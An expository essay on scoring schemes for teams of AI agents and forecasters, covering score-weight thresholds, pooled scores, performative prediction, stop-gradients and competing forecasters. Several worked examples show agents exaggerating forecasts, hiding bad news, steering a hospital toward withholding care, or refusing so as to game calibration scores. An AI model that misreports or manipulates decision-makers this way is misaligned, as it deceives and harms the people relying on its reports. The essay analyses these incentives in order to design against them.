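A standard model of noisy learning can quantify this. In the model, one randomly chosen agent at a time reconsiders its plan. It picks each plan with probability proportional to e^(pay/τ), where τ sets the amount of noise, and reports honestly. Because Φ tracks each agent's pay, the long-run share of time the team spends on any combination of plans is proportional to e^(Φ/τ). With τ = 0.1 and α = 1, both agents switch 98% of the time. With α = 3, both follow "always A" 93% of the time and both switch only 6% of the time, even though each would earn more if both switched.

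Agents that read the rules and reason about them may behave differently. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* provides some evidence from a game with a private cost instead of a private score. Each of two agents either stays local or makes a query, at cost k, that helps the other. Both do better if both query, as long as k is below 0.30. Once k passes 0.15, an agent whose partner queries does better by staying local. Staying local is risk-dominant at every positive k, by the even-odds test above.

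OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol queried in 99% of cases at a cost of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 always queried when querying was free, and in 46% of cases at 0.30 and 13% at 0.40. Both models kept cooperating well past the point where a lone agent should stop, and stopped roughly where cooperation was no longer worthwhile for the pair. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, queried in 56% of cases when querying was free and in only 6% at 0.15. Each figure comes from three batches of 15 episodes.

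In a second experiment, the partners were scripted, so the agents could calculate the right answer. Opus still queried in 46% of the decisions where querying lowered its own payoff, and Fable in 98%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the private loss and prioritised protecting the other agent from an unsafe choice. A principal therefore cannot safely predict a model's response to a score weight with a formula that assumes the model maximises its own payoff. I would treat 2.22 as the more cautious limit for agents that learn by trial and error, and only as a warning for agents that reason from a prompt.

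### Larger teams

Now let n agents all have to use the same format. An agent that alone stops switching still loses 0.8 of common reward and gains 0.18α, so the first threshold stays at 4.44. The potential, however, now contains n scores, and it favours "always A" when

9 + nα > 9.8 + 0.82nα, or α > 4.44/n.

For ten agents that is 0.44, and for a hundred it is 0.044.

With ten agents and α = 1, each agent earns 10.62 if all of them switch and 10 if none do. Switching is worthwhile for an agent only if it thinks the chance that all nine others will switch is above 22.5%. If it treats their choices as independent, it must think each of them is at least 85% likely to switch. A weight that worked when a principal tested it on two agents can therefore fail with ten.

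The first threshold stays fixed as the team grows only because one agent that fails to switch ruins the whole job. Suppose instead that the news-day reward is 8 multiplied by the share of agents that take B. One agent's switch then adds only 0.8/n to the common reward on average, and an agent will unilaterally stop switching once α exceeds 4.44/n. Below that threshold, switching is better for each agent whatever the others do, so this version has no trap. In both versions, though, the principal should make α smaller as the team grows.

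### How much can a small private reward cost?

When agents have only a common reward, the best outcome for the team is always an equilibrium, though there may be worse equilibria too. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos, 2025) studies what happens when team members also have preferences of their own. In one example, each of a carrier's vehicles cares more about its own travel costs than about the total. For costs of a particular form, the paper shows when every equilibrium is best for the team, and how far from the best an equilibrium can be otherwise. The model leaves out randomness, so nothing in it corresponds to the news.

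For accuracy scores, the potential Φ limits how much common reward U can be lost. A plan that maximises Φ can have a lower U than the plans that are best for U only if higher scores make up for the difference. Under the quadratic score, no agent can score more than 1, so the loss is at most α times the total amount by which the agents' honest scores fall short of 1 under the plans that are best for U. In the two-agent game with news, each agent falls short by 0.18, so the limit is 0.36α. At α = 2.22 this is 0.8, exactly what the principal loses when the agents move from switching to "always A".

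So at least one equilibrium is nearly as good as the best outcome if α is small enough. The limit doesn't apply to every equilibrium, since "always B" loses 3.6 at any weight.

Private rewards in general have no such limit. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's service-quality game, each agent earns the quality of the weaker part, and the agent that supplied that part gets a bonus of 4, which is split in a tie. If both choose the top quality of 7, each earns 9. If one drops to 6, it earns 6 plus the whole bonus, or 10. The other then earns only 6, but can earn 9 by dropping to 5. The undercutting continues until both are at 0 and each earns 2. It stops there because an agent that raised its quality alone would lose its share of the bonus and gain nothing.

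The game is a form of the *traveler's dilemma*, which the economist Kaushik Basu described in 1994. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect that typical learning algorithms that consider only their own payoff would also end up at 0. They note that adding more quality levels can bring the agents' goals arbitrarily close to the principal's, relative to the stakes. If quality ran from 0 to 700 with the same bonus of 4, the only equilibrium would still be 0, and the principal would lose 700 because of a private reward of at most 4.

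The bonus is so harmful because it depends on the partner's choice, and each agent can take it from the other by going slightly lower. Agents can't take an accuracy score from each other this way, because each score depends only on the agent's own report and action.

This is also why the service game has no potential. In a game with a potential, the movers' gains and losses sum to zero over any round trip in which one agent changes at a time. In the service game, if the agents' qualities go from (0, 1) to (1, 1), (1, 2), (0, 2) and back to (0, 1), the movers lose 1, 2, 1 and 0 in turn, so their gains and losses sum to −4.

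A principal could unintentionally encourage sabotage by giving a prize to the most accurate agent on the team. Each agent's private reward would then depend on the others' scores, so an agent could win by disrupting its partners' work and forcing them to depart from their forecasts. Scoring each agent separately avoids that motive.

### Own scores or pooled scores

The principal could also add all the scores together and pay the sum to everyone. Each agent would then receive

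U + α · (the sum of all the agents' scores),

which is Φ itself. An agent that changes its own report or plan gains exactly what it would have gained when paid only for its own score. The equilibria are the same under both schemes, and so are the shares of time in the model of noisy learning. Pooling does not remove either threshold.

Pooling the scores does change which equilibrium the agents would choose if they could decide together. When each agent is rewarded for its own score, two agents both prefer switching in response to news up to a weight of α = 4.44. With pooled scores, that limit falls to 2.22 for two agents and 0.44 for ten. If the agents can agree on a plan beforehand, or a training method searches for the joint plan with the highest reward, pooling therefore makes them give up this useful response at a much lower weight.

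Giving every agent the average score instead of the sum would move the agents' shared preference back to 4.44, but it would also give each agent less reason to report carefully. An agent that exaggerates from 70% to 90% loses 0.08α when it receives its own score, but only 0.008α when it receives the average of ten scores.

Pooling can also make agents reluctant to share bad news. Suppose both have reported 0.9/0.1, and only agent 1 discovers that A is broken. If it tells its partner, both take B, the common reward is 8, and each scores −0.62. If it stays silent and they both take A, the common reward is 0 and each scores 0.98. With individual scores, agent 1 gains by staying silent only if α exceeds 5. With pooled scores, its partner's drop in score also counts, so the threshold falls to 2.5, or 5/n in a team of n.

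Pooled rewards are also harder to learn from. When ten agents switch on a news day, each agent's own score drops by 1.6 compared with an ordinary day, and the pooled score drops by 16, so nine tenths of the change in an agent's accuracy payment comes from what the others did.

The case for pooling is stronger when a task takes several steps and the agents are scored along the way. *Markov potential games* extend the idea of a potential to such tasks, in which the situation changes from step to step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists conditions under which a game belongs to this class. One condition is both that the agents' actions don't affect which situation comes next and that the rewards in each situation have a potential. A team that gets an unrelated task every morning meets this condition.

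When agents work on one code base all day, one agent's actions can lower another's prediction score. Agent 1 may rewrite a module that agent 2 had predicted it would edit in the next hour, so agent 2 does something else and scores lower. Φ includes that loss but agent 1's own reward does not, so the two no longer always rise and fall together, and the guarantees that depend on Φ no longer hold. If the scores are pooled, agent 1 shares the loss with everyone else, and all the agents still have the same reward.

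## What changes when the agents see each other's predictions before acting?

Oka and colleagues' proof relies on replacing a false report with the true one while the agent's plan, and so its gross utility, stays the same. If the principal publishes all the reports before the agents act, agent 2 reads the new report and may act differently, which changes U. Agent 1 may lose more from that change than it gains in score.

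The rest of the proof still holds. The agents act simultaneously, so once they have seen each other's reports, agent 1 can no longer influence agent 2 and has no reason to depart from its best plan, although it may have reported something other than that plan.

### Why an agent would tell its partners the truth

Agents that share a reward seem to have little reason to mislead each other. If agent 1's partners respond to an honest report of its plan with the actions that maximize U given that plan, a false report can't lead them to better actions, and it lowers agent 1's score. Agent 1 therefore does best to report honestly, whichever plan it has chosen.

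A similar argument underlies a scheme by Boeken and colleagues, which rewards a forecaster with the decision-maker's utility plus a scaled score. The forecaster predicts what would follow from each available action, and the decision-maker takes the action that looks best given those predictions. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action, correct forecasts already earn the most from the utility alone, but incorrect forecasts that lead to the same action earn just as much. The score breaks this tie for predictions about the action taken, but its range has to be smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions.

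Without that limit, the forecaster might steer the decision-maker toward a worse action with a more predictable outcome. In one of their examples, one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy scores better by giving the first action a 20% chance of success. The decision-maker then takes the second action, whose outcome is easier to predict, and nobody finds out that the 20% was wrong because the first action is never tried.

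In the principal's scheme, agent 1 forecasts its own action. Its plan determines how predictable that action is, whatever its partners do, so the argument for honesty holds without an upper limit on α. The principal still needs a limit to keep the agents on a good plan. In the game with news, the exact limit is 4.44, but Boeken and colleagues' condition would allow α only up to 0.4 because it limits the score's whole range, 2α, to the 0.8 at stake.

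The argument for honesty assumes that the partners care only about U, treat the report as accurate and, if there are several of them, find the best joint reply. It also assumes that the report contains enough information for them to choose well. Suppose rain has a 50% chance. An agent that takes A whenever it rains and one that takes A whenever it is dry both report a 50% chance of A, but a partner that wants to match the agent's action needs opposite plans for the two.

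### When a false report raises the common reward

Each partner cares about its own accuracy score as well as U. Suppose α = 4 in the 10/6 game and agent 2 has already published "B, with certainty". Agent 1 wants to use A, but its tool for A works on only 80% of days. On the other days it has to use B, and it learns whether the tool works only after reporting.

Agent 1's honest report would be 80%. Agent 2's best reply for U is then A, which yields 8 on average, while B yields 1.2. But agent 2 would get 8 − 4 = 4 in total from A and 1.2 + 4 = 5.2 from B, so it stays with B. If agent 1 reports 90%, agent 2 expects 9 − 4 = 5 from A and 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 from B, so it takes A. The exaggeration lowers agent 1's score by only 0.08 and raises the common reward from 1.2 to 8. Agent 1 also earns more this way (10.64) than by honestly reporting B and always taking it (10). Both published forecasts are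 now wrong, and agent 2 is worse off than if it had kept to B.

The score does little to prevent this, because the penalty grows with the square of the error and is almost zero for small exaggerations. α would have to be 340 for the penalty on a ten-point exaggeration to match the 6.8 that agent 1 gains here, and agents stop responding to news at far lower values of α. If agent 2 came to expect exaggeration, it could discount agent 1's predictions, but then an honest report of 90% would no longer persuade it either.

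A partner with no score of its own can still respond badly out of habit. Suppose agent 2 earns only the common reward U and takes A only when agent 1 reports at least 95%. If agent 1 will take A on 90% of days, it does best to report 95%. This lowers its expected score by 0.005α and raises the common reward from 0.6 to 9.

Agents can settle into a stable pattern that earns the best common reward but gives the principal a forecast that is always wrong. For example, agent 2 might have learned to take A when agent 1 reports B, and B when agent 1 reports A. Agent 1 then does best to report B with certainty and take A, for a total of 10 − α. If it reported A instead, agent 2 would take B, and agent 1 would get α by taking A as reported or 6 − α by taking B to match agent 2. When α is below 3, each agent's behaviour is the best reply to the other's after either report, so neither has a reason to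 change.

### Forecasts that move the event

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) works out how far an expert's forecast will stray from the truth when the forecast influences the event. The expert reports probabilities p, and the event then has probabilities f(p). The expert knows f and wants the highest expected score. A report is honest if it is a fixed point, f(p) = p. If f is continuous, there is at least one fixed point. If any change in the report also moves the probabilities by less than some fixed fraction of that change, there is exactly one.

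In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money based on the forecast. If the AI forecasts a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, the actual chance will match the forecast. Under the quadratic score, these honest forecasts average 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82 respectively. But the AI gets its highest average score, 0.89, by forecasting a run with certainty, which raises the actual chance to 94.6%, slightly below the forecast.

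The AI gains from moving the event's probability toward 0 or 1, where the event is easier to predict, and loses from being inaccurate. A small exaggeration of an honest report brings a gain proportional to its size but a loss proportional to the square of its size, so some exaggeration usually raises the AI's score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is some f with only one fixed point for which a false report scores best. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

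The table shows the effect under the quadratic score when the only honest forecast is 60%. The first column is the number of percentage points the chance moves for each percentage point the forecast moves.

| Influence of the forecast | Best report | Resulting chance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 65% | 61.25% | 3.75 points |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 20 points |

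The separate forecasting program described earlier, which reported 100% when the honest answer was 83%, also had an influence of 0.4.

For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound on the error under the quadratic score is half the influence, or 12.5 points at an influence of 0.25. The corresponding figure for the logarithmic score is about 5.6 points. Special scoring rules can make the error as small as the principal likes, but only by making accuracy matter far more for some probabilities than for others. With an influence of 0.5 and a permitted error of 0.01, the rule Oesterheld and colleagues construct penalizes a slight misreport near two thirds about 360 times as heavily as one near one half. They prove that every rule this accurate has similarly uneven stakes, and warn that an AI trained with one might predict badly wherever the stakes are low.

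With three outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given degree of influence. With two outcomes, changing a report can only raise or lower one probability, but with three, the report can also move along a set of distributions that would all earn the same score if they were true. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an f for which such a move pushes the event toward a distribution that is easier to predict, and the forecaster gains more from the push than it loses in accuracy.

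They also simulated 1,000 random cases with five outcomes, of which 948 finished in the allotted time. The Euclidean distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. The position of the fixed point predicted this error slightly better than the strength of the influence did, and the error tended to be larger when the honest forecast was far from even odds.

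These results apply directly if the principal asks agent 1 to forecast agent 2's action and agent 2 reads the forecast. They apply less directly to an agent that forecasts itself, because its report doesn't fix its action. Once it has chosen a plan, an honest report always maximises its expected score, so it lies only to influence its partners, and only to raise U. The numerical bounds don't carry over, partly because a partner's reply can change abruptly. In the example with the unreliable tool, agent 2 switched from B to A when the report passed 87.5%. Agents are still drawn toward extreme predictions, since an agent can also raise its score by choosing a more predictable plan.

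### A report as a commitment

When reports are public, anyone who knows α and reads a report that gives one action probability 1 can take into account that the agent loses 2α if it acts differently.

In the 10/6 game, seeing each other's predictions before acting can move a team off the worse format. Suppose α = 4 and both agents expect to report and take B, for a total of 10 each. Now suppose agent 1 instead reports A with certainty. Even if agent 2 takes B, agent 1 gets 4 by keeping to A and only 6 − 4 = 2 by switching to B, so it will take A. Agent 2 can work this out. If it has reported B, it gets 10 − 4 = 6 by switching to A and 4 by keeping to B, so it switches, and agent 1 gets 14. If agent 2 anticipates this before reporting, it reports A as well, and both get 14.

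The same reasoning works for any α between 3 and 5, so "both take B" is no longer an equilibrium for agents that foresee each other's responses. When the reports were sealed, both formats were equilibria at every α. If α is below 3, agent 1 might still take B because its partner does, so its report doesn't show what it will do. If α is above 5, agent 2 takes B as it reported, and the formats don't match. The backwards code also fails when α is above 3, because an agent that reports A with certainty will then take A whatever its partner does.

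Commitment is harmful when the plan should change. In the game with news, suppose both agents have reported A with certainty and then learn that format A is broken. If its partner switches to B, an agent gets 8 − α by switching too and α by staying with A, so they can still switch together only if α is at most 4. If α is higher, both deliver the broken format and get a common reward of 0 and a perfect accuracy score.

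With a smaller α, public reports give the agents a way to leave "always A". Agent 1 can report 90/10 when agent 2 expected it to report A with certainty, which suggests that agent 1 will switch if A breaks. If agent 2 understands this, it can switch on the same day, even though it reported A with certainty itself. But the report doesn't commit agent 1 to switching. When A is broken, agent 1 still scores 1.6α more by taking A than by taking B, so agent 2 has to trust it to switch.

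### When no forecast is right

Sometimes no public forecast can be correct, because people's response to it changes the chance of the event. Boeken (2026), in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, gives the example of an event that has an 80% chance if nobody intervenes and a 25% chance if somebody does. People intervene only when the forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% therefore lowers the chance to 25%, and any other forecast leaves it at 80%.

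The forecaster can avoid this by giving both numbers, 80% without intervention and 25% with it. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast can affect the event only through the variable it is conditional on. Even when a correct forecast exists, a scoring rule may not elicit it. In another of their examples, the event has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under the other, and the score is minus the squared error. The correct forecast leads to the first action and has an expected score of −0.25. Reporting 40% for both actions leads to the second action and has a higher expected score, −0.21, although both numbers are wrong.

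An agent's forecast of its own action fails Boeken and colleagues' condition because the report directly influences the action through the score. Such forecasts can make themselves false, as a small game shows. Two agents each choose task X or task Y, and the common reward is 10 if they choose different tasks and 0 if they choose the same one. Both report X with certainty. Each then reads that its partner will do X, and can get 10 − α by switching to Y or α by staying with X. If α is below 5 and each expects the other to stay, both switch to Y, so both reports are wrong and the common reward is 0. If α is above 5, both stay with X, so the reports are honest but the common reward is still 0.

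### Revising the reports until they settle

The principal could let the agents revise their reports until none wants to change its report again, and score only the final versions. For a single forecaster, the simplest procedure replaces each report with the probabilities that would result from it. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this converges to the only fixed point from any starting report if the report's influence is below 1. If the separate forecasting program from earlier starts at 70%, the agent would take A 78% of the time, so the program revises its forecast to 78%, then to 81.2% and 82.5%, and approaches 83.3%. Each revision removes 60% of the remaining error.

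This works because the program treats the agent's last reaction as fixed when it revises its report. If the program accounted for how its new report would change the agent's behaviour, it would report 100%.

When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one repeated revision reaches. In the bank example, any forecast between 10% and 60% is revised down to 10%, and any forecast between 60% and 90% is revised up to 90%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, worries that an AI system could steer the world by choosing among self-fulfilling answers. He proposes that the system instead report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion. For simple questions where a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the set runs from the event's probability without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated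 revision would reach from there. If the bank had a 30% chance of a run without a forecast, the answer would be "between 10% and 30%".

Such an answer always exists, but Heitzig points out that proper scoring rules have difficulty eliciting sets, so the principal could not simply use such answers in its scheme. Removing the choice could also leave the principal worse off in the 10/6 game, where it wants the agents to choose the self-fulfilling report that leads to 10.

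When two agents revise at once, each also reacts to the other's changes. In the game with two tasks, suppose each agent sets its report for X on the opposite side of 50% from its partner's, and k times as far from 50%. When k is less than 1, both reports converge to 50%. If the agents then choose at random with those probabilities, both forecasts are honest, but the agents choose the same task half the time.

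When k is greater than 1, agents that start on opposite sides of 50% move further apart until one reports X and the other Y. Agents that start on the same side keep switching sides together and never settle. With k = 2, if both start at 60%, they both move to 30%, then 90%, and then alternate between 0% and 100%.

Agents that take turns avoid chasing each other's reports. If agent 1 reports X, agent 2 replies with Y, and agent 1 has no reason to change. Small simultaneous steps can also work. Suppose the agents start by predicting X with 70% and 60% probability, and each moves a tenth of the way toward its best reply in every round. Agent 2's report falls below 50% in the second round, and from then on agent 1 moves toward X and agent 2 toward Y. But if both start at exactly 60%, their reports stay identical in every round.

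## How can accuracy be rewarded without rewarding predictable behaviour?

The quadratic score rewards two things at once. When an agent with action distribution p reports q, its expected score is

(sum of the squared probabilities in p) − (squared distance between q and p).

The squared distance penalises wrong reports, as the principal wants. The sum of squares doesn't depend on the report, but it is higher for more predictable behaviour, which is why agents in the game with news move from "switch on the news" to "always A". The principal can't subtract the sum of squares from the payment, because it sees only one action per report and doesn't know p.

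### A small score weight

A small α shrinks both parts together. Suppose some news arrives with probability ε, and responding to it is worth g on the days when it comes. An agent that plans to respond gains εg in expected common reward and loses 2ε(1 − ε)α in expected score, so it responds only if

g > 2α(1 − ε).

In the game with news, g is 8 and ε is 0.1, which gives the earlier threshold of 4.44. For rare news, the condition is roughly g > 2α however rare the news is, because the gain and the loss shrink together. With α = 0.2, an agent ignores rare news if responding is worth less than about 0.4. A small weight therefore confines the damage to low-stakes news but doesn't eliminate it.

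To choose α, the principal needs to know how much is at stake in the agent's choices. Boeken and colleagues assume a known minimum gap in expected utility between any two actions. They suggest this is reasonable for a bold yes-or-no choice, such as whether to perform a risky operation or launch a big marketing campaign, but an agent that makes many small choices in a day has no such gap.

A small α also makes the reward for accuracy hard to notice. Suppose twenty agents all have to use the same format. The potential favours "always A" above α = 0.22, so the principal sets α to 0.2. An agent that switches formats in response to the news uses A 90% of the time, and if it reports 100% instead of 90%, its expected reward falls by only 0.004. The standard deviation of its total reward from run to run is about 0.7, mostly because the common reward is lower on news days. If the agent learned only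 from its total reward, it would need about 250,000 runs with each report before the difference reached two standard errors.

If the agent saw its score separately from U, about 5,900 runs with each report would be enough. If it also used the scoring formula to calculate what both reports would have earned on the same runs, it would need about 144. Neither number depends on α, which is a good reason to keep the two rewards separate during training.

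### Training the report and the behaviour separately

The principal can train the agent's *policy*, the part that chooses actions, only on the common reward, and train the part that writes the report only on the score. The policy then gains nothing by being predictable. In the game with news, "switch on the news" is an equilibrium at every α. "Always A" is also an equilibrium, but the score doesn't keep the agents there, so they can try B on news days without losing anything.

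If the report influences behaviour, the reporting part might still try to make that behaviour more predictable. The separate forecasting program described earlier did this when it reported 100% instead of the honest 83%. (If it forecast A with probability q, the agent took A with probability 0.5 + 0.4q.)

A *stop-gradient* can prevent this. Training usually adjusts a network in the direction that raises its score fastest, called the gradient. Raising the forecast changes the expected score directly, because the scoring formula compares the forecast with the agent's behaviour, and indirectly, because the forecast changes that behaviour. A stop-gradient makes training treat the behaviour as fixed, so that only the direct effect counts. At a forecast of 100%, the direct effect of raising the forecast is −0.4 per unit of probability and the indirect effect is +0.8. The full gradient is therefore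 +0.4, which keeps the forecast at 100%. A stop-gradient removes the indirect effect, so training lowers the forecast.

That push disappears only when the forecast is the best one for the behaviour it has produced. Under a strictly proper rule, the best forecast is the honest one, so training can settle only at a fixed point, here 83%. Treutlein and Hudson prove this equivalence for events with two outcomes in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. They also describe the problem as a game in which one player chooses the forecast to maximise its score and the other chooses a probability to match the forecast's real effect. The equilibria are exactly the fixed points.

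Ordinary training on recorded outcomes has a built-in stop-gradient, because it adjusts forecasts to score better while taking each outcome as given. Treutlein and Hudson show that such training converges to a fixed point if it starts nearby, its steps are small enough, and a one-point rise in the forecast at that point raises the event's probability by less than one point.

Separate training has its own drawbacks. The policy no longer has an incentive to match the report. With α = 5, the accuracy reward led the photographer to settle on one choice for cloudy days, but with separate training she could go on tossing a coin. Her honest report would then be 80/20 instead of 90/10, which is less useful for planning. The report also has to be updated as training changes the policy.

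If the agents publish their reports, the starting point again helps determine which of several fixed points they reach. Treutlein and Hudson see an advantage in this, because an AI system that doesn't choose among fixed points cannot choose one that serves a bad goal. They still think the safest forecasters are those that predict only what they cannot influence.

### How the separation leaks

Some training methods bring the indirect effect back. A *policy gradient* method tries different outputs and makes those followed by higher rewards more likely. It doesn't require a model of how a forecast changes behaviour, because the reward already reflects that change. This would move the forecasting program back to 100%, the forecast with the highest average score. Treutlein and Hudson point out that the same happens if a program learns the average score of each possible forecast and picks the one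 with the highest.

If the reward at the end of a run is the sum U + α · S, a policy gradient credits both the report and the action with the whole sum, so the agent is again rewarded for being predictable. To avoid this with language models, Li, Wu and colleagues have a model state its confidence before it answers (*Confidence Before Answering*, 2026). They use the accuracy score to update only the words that state the confidence, and correctness to update only the answer. They warn that if training improves answers first and confidence afterwards, a model can raise its accuracy score by changing its answers, for example by refusing. Refusing raises the score because a model that refuses every question can correctly state a 0% chance of answering correctly.

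Even this separation is incomplete when the same network weights produce both the report and the action, because an update meant for the report can also change behaviour. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that for an overconfident model, the updates for accuracy and for calibration conflict, provided that its more confident responses are more often correct. The paper's method also gives each part of the output its own reward, and its average accuracy on mathematics problems was 4.3% higher than that of a method that sums the rewards. Separate networks would more completely prevent updates to the report from changing behaviour, but the reporting network would then have to learn information about the agent's plans that the policy network already contains.

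Selection between training runs can also reward predictable behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested the effect of such selection on a learner that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the learner's current reward by 0.5 and raises its reward in the next round by 1. The learner was meant to maximise only its current reward, so it should have defected, and ordinary learners almost always did.

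Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners in large populations now often cooperated. No learner was optimising for its next round, but selection favoured those whose earlier choices had led to higher rewards. Even without this selection, a simple learner that estimated the average reward of each action cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. It tended to repeat its actions, so it often cooperated just after cooperating, when its rewards were high.

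A principal could make the same mistake in the game with news. Suppose it trains twenty teams with perfectly separated rewards, then keeps the teams with the most accurate reports. Agents that always take A score higher on accuracy than agents that switch, so the principal keeps the teams that ignore the news, even though no agent was rewarded for ignoring it. The principal should select policies by U alone, and compare reporting programs only on how well they predict the same policy.

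Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the next learner in each copy gets the benefit of what the previous one did. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in most of their tests, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. The remedy didn't work well in their simulation of a news recommender. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets a stricter rule that the real-world effects of a prediction must never feed back into the predictor's training. This rules out choosing between saved versions of the predictor by their errors after deployment.

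Separate training may also fail because of the goals the system learns. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) notes that a model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score even if training never rewarded its influence on outcomes. Similarly, a language model that reads "your reward is U + α · S" in its instructions may try to maximise the sum, however its developers handled the gradients.

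### Scoring several runs together

A principal that can run an agent several times after a single report can score that report without rewarding predictability. Boeken and colleagues propose rewarding forecasters according to an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the true probabilities.

With two actions and two runs, their formula for the quadratic score is simple. Count A as 1 and B as 0, subtract the reported probability of A from the result of each run, and multiply the two differences. For a report of 90%, the penalties are:

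| Actions in the two runs | Penalty | Probability if the report is honest |
|---|---|---|
| **A and A** | 0.01 | 81% |
| **One A and one B** | −0.09 | 18% |
| **B and B** | 0.81 | 1% |

The average penalty for an honest agent is 0.0081 − 0.0162 + 0.0081 = 0. The average is zero for every honest report, whether the agent takes A 50%, 90% or 100% of the time. If the agent took A every time after reporting 90%, the average penalty would be 0.01, the square of its 0.1 error. With more runs, the formula averages the product over all pairs of runs.

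If the principal rewards each agent with U minus α times this penalty, an agent can choose the plan that is best for U and report it honestly without losing any reward. The agent is also free to respond to the news, because its action in this run doesn't change the expected penalty as long as it follows its plan in the other run.

Li and colleagues use a simpler version, comparing a model's stated confidence with its average success over a group of attempts. Scoring a report against the average of G independent runs still penalises unpredictable behaviour, but only 1/G as much as scoring it against a single run. With eight runs per report, the threshold in the game with news would rise from 4.44 to about 35.6.

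Both methods need news that is independent from run to run. If the same broken tool affects both runs, an agent that switches takes A in both or B in both. Its average penalty after an honest 90% report is then 0.09, while an agent that always takes A has no penalty, so the score again rewards predictable behaviour. Repeating runs is also easier in a test environment than on a real task that agents can do only once.

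### Two forecasters in competition

A forecaster has less reason to distort its forecast if the forecast has little influence on the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson prove a version of this for a simplified prediction market that publishes a weighted average of its traders' forecasts. If the separate forecasting program were replaced by ten such programs, each with an equal share in a published average, each would forecast 85.7%, and the agent would take A 84.3% of the time. The error would fall from 10 percentage points to 1.4.

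Hudson removes the motive to make outcomes predictable by rewarding each forecaster with the difference between its own score and the others' average score. If a forecaster makes the outcome easier to predict, the others' scores rise too, which cancels out its gain.

In one of Hudson's examples, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No single forecast can be right, as in the earlier example where a forecast above 50% made people intervene. Even with a stop-gradient, the forecast would keep swinging back and forth across 70% during training. A forecaster that maximised its score would report exactly 70%, and the patient would get no extra care.

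If the hospital asked a lone forecaster for the risks with and without extra care, the forecaster would do best to claim falsely that extra care raises the risk above 90%. The hospital would then not provide extra care, leaving the risk at 90%, which is easier to predict than the 20% risk with extra care. Under the quadratic score, the lie raises the forecaster's expected score from 0.68 to 0.82.

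Suppose two forecasters compete and the hospital believes the more favourable forecast for each option. If both claim a 95% risk with extra care, each receives 0. If one switches to the honest forecast of 20%, the hospital provides the care, and the honest forecaster outscores the other by 2 × 0.75² = 1.125.

Hudson's main theorem generalises this. With at least two forecasters and this way of reading their forecasts, it is an equilibrium for everyone to forecast honestly, and the decision-maker takes its most preferred action in every equilibrium. The proof uses the fact that each forecaster's expected reward in equilibrium is 0. If the forecasts made a bad action look best, some forecaster could get more than 0 by being honest about that action. If they made the best action look too bad to choose, a forecaster could get more than 0 by reporting it honestly, which would cause the decision-maker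 to choose it.

With two forecasters, averaging their forecasts also works if the decision-maker maximises expected utility. With three or more, it can fail because one honest forecaster may not outweigh the rest. A stricter rule, always to try an action that the forecasters disagree about, makes them honest about every action. But even tiny forecasting errors can lead to terrible choices under this rule.

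Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only rules based on this difference have the property. These rules may also add an amount that depends on the other forecasts. Hudson concludes that a training process is unlikely to produce such an incentive for honesty by accident.

The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If the other forecaster in the hospital example knows nothing and always reports 50/50, its quadratic score is 0.5 whatever happens. Subtracting that constant from the first forecaster's score doesn't change which report is best for the first forecaster, so it again gains by lying about extra care.

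Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences chose among the actions, usually favouring those whose forecast outcomes it preferred. Hudson trained the forecasting models with gradients that included their influence on the decision-maker's choice, to make manipulation as easy as possible to learn.

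Models trained on their own score became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, because they steered it towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's utility levelled off early. Models trained on the difference in scores became more accurate on both measures, and the decision-maker's utility kept rising. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

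In one version, each model competed against a frozen copy of itself. This produced nearly the same gradients as a stop-gradient, because the model's influence on the choice changes its own score and the copy's score equally, and so cancels out. In another, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. This removed more of the learned manipulation, and removed it faster, than training without any reward for influence.

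Unlike a stop-gradient, the subtraction is part of the reward, so a policy gradient takes it into account. If the separate forecasting program competed against a copy that stayed at the honest 83%, and the agent responded only to the program, the program would lose by raising its forecast to 100%, scoring 0.80 to the copy's 0.81. This protection depends on how strongly the agent reacts. If each extra point in the forecast raised the agent's probability by more than half a point, that probability would end up closer to the program's new forecast than to the copy's, and the program would win by exaggerating.

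### When the agent competes over its own action

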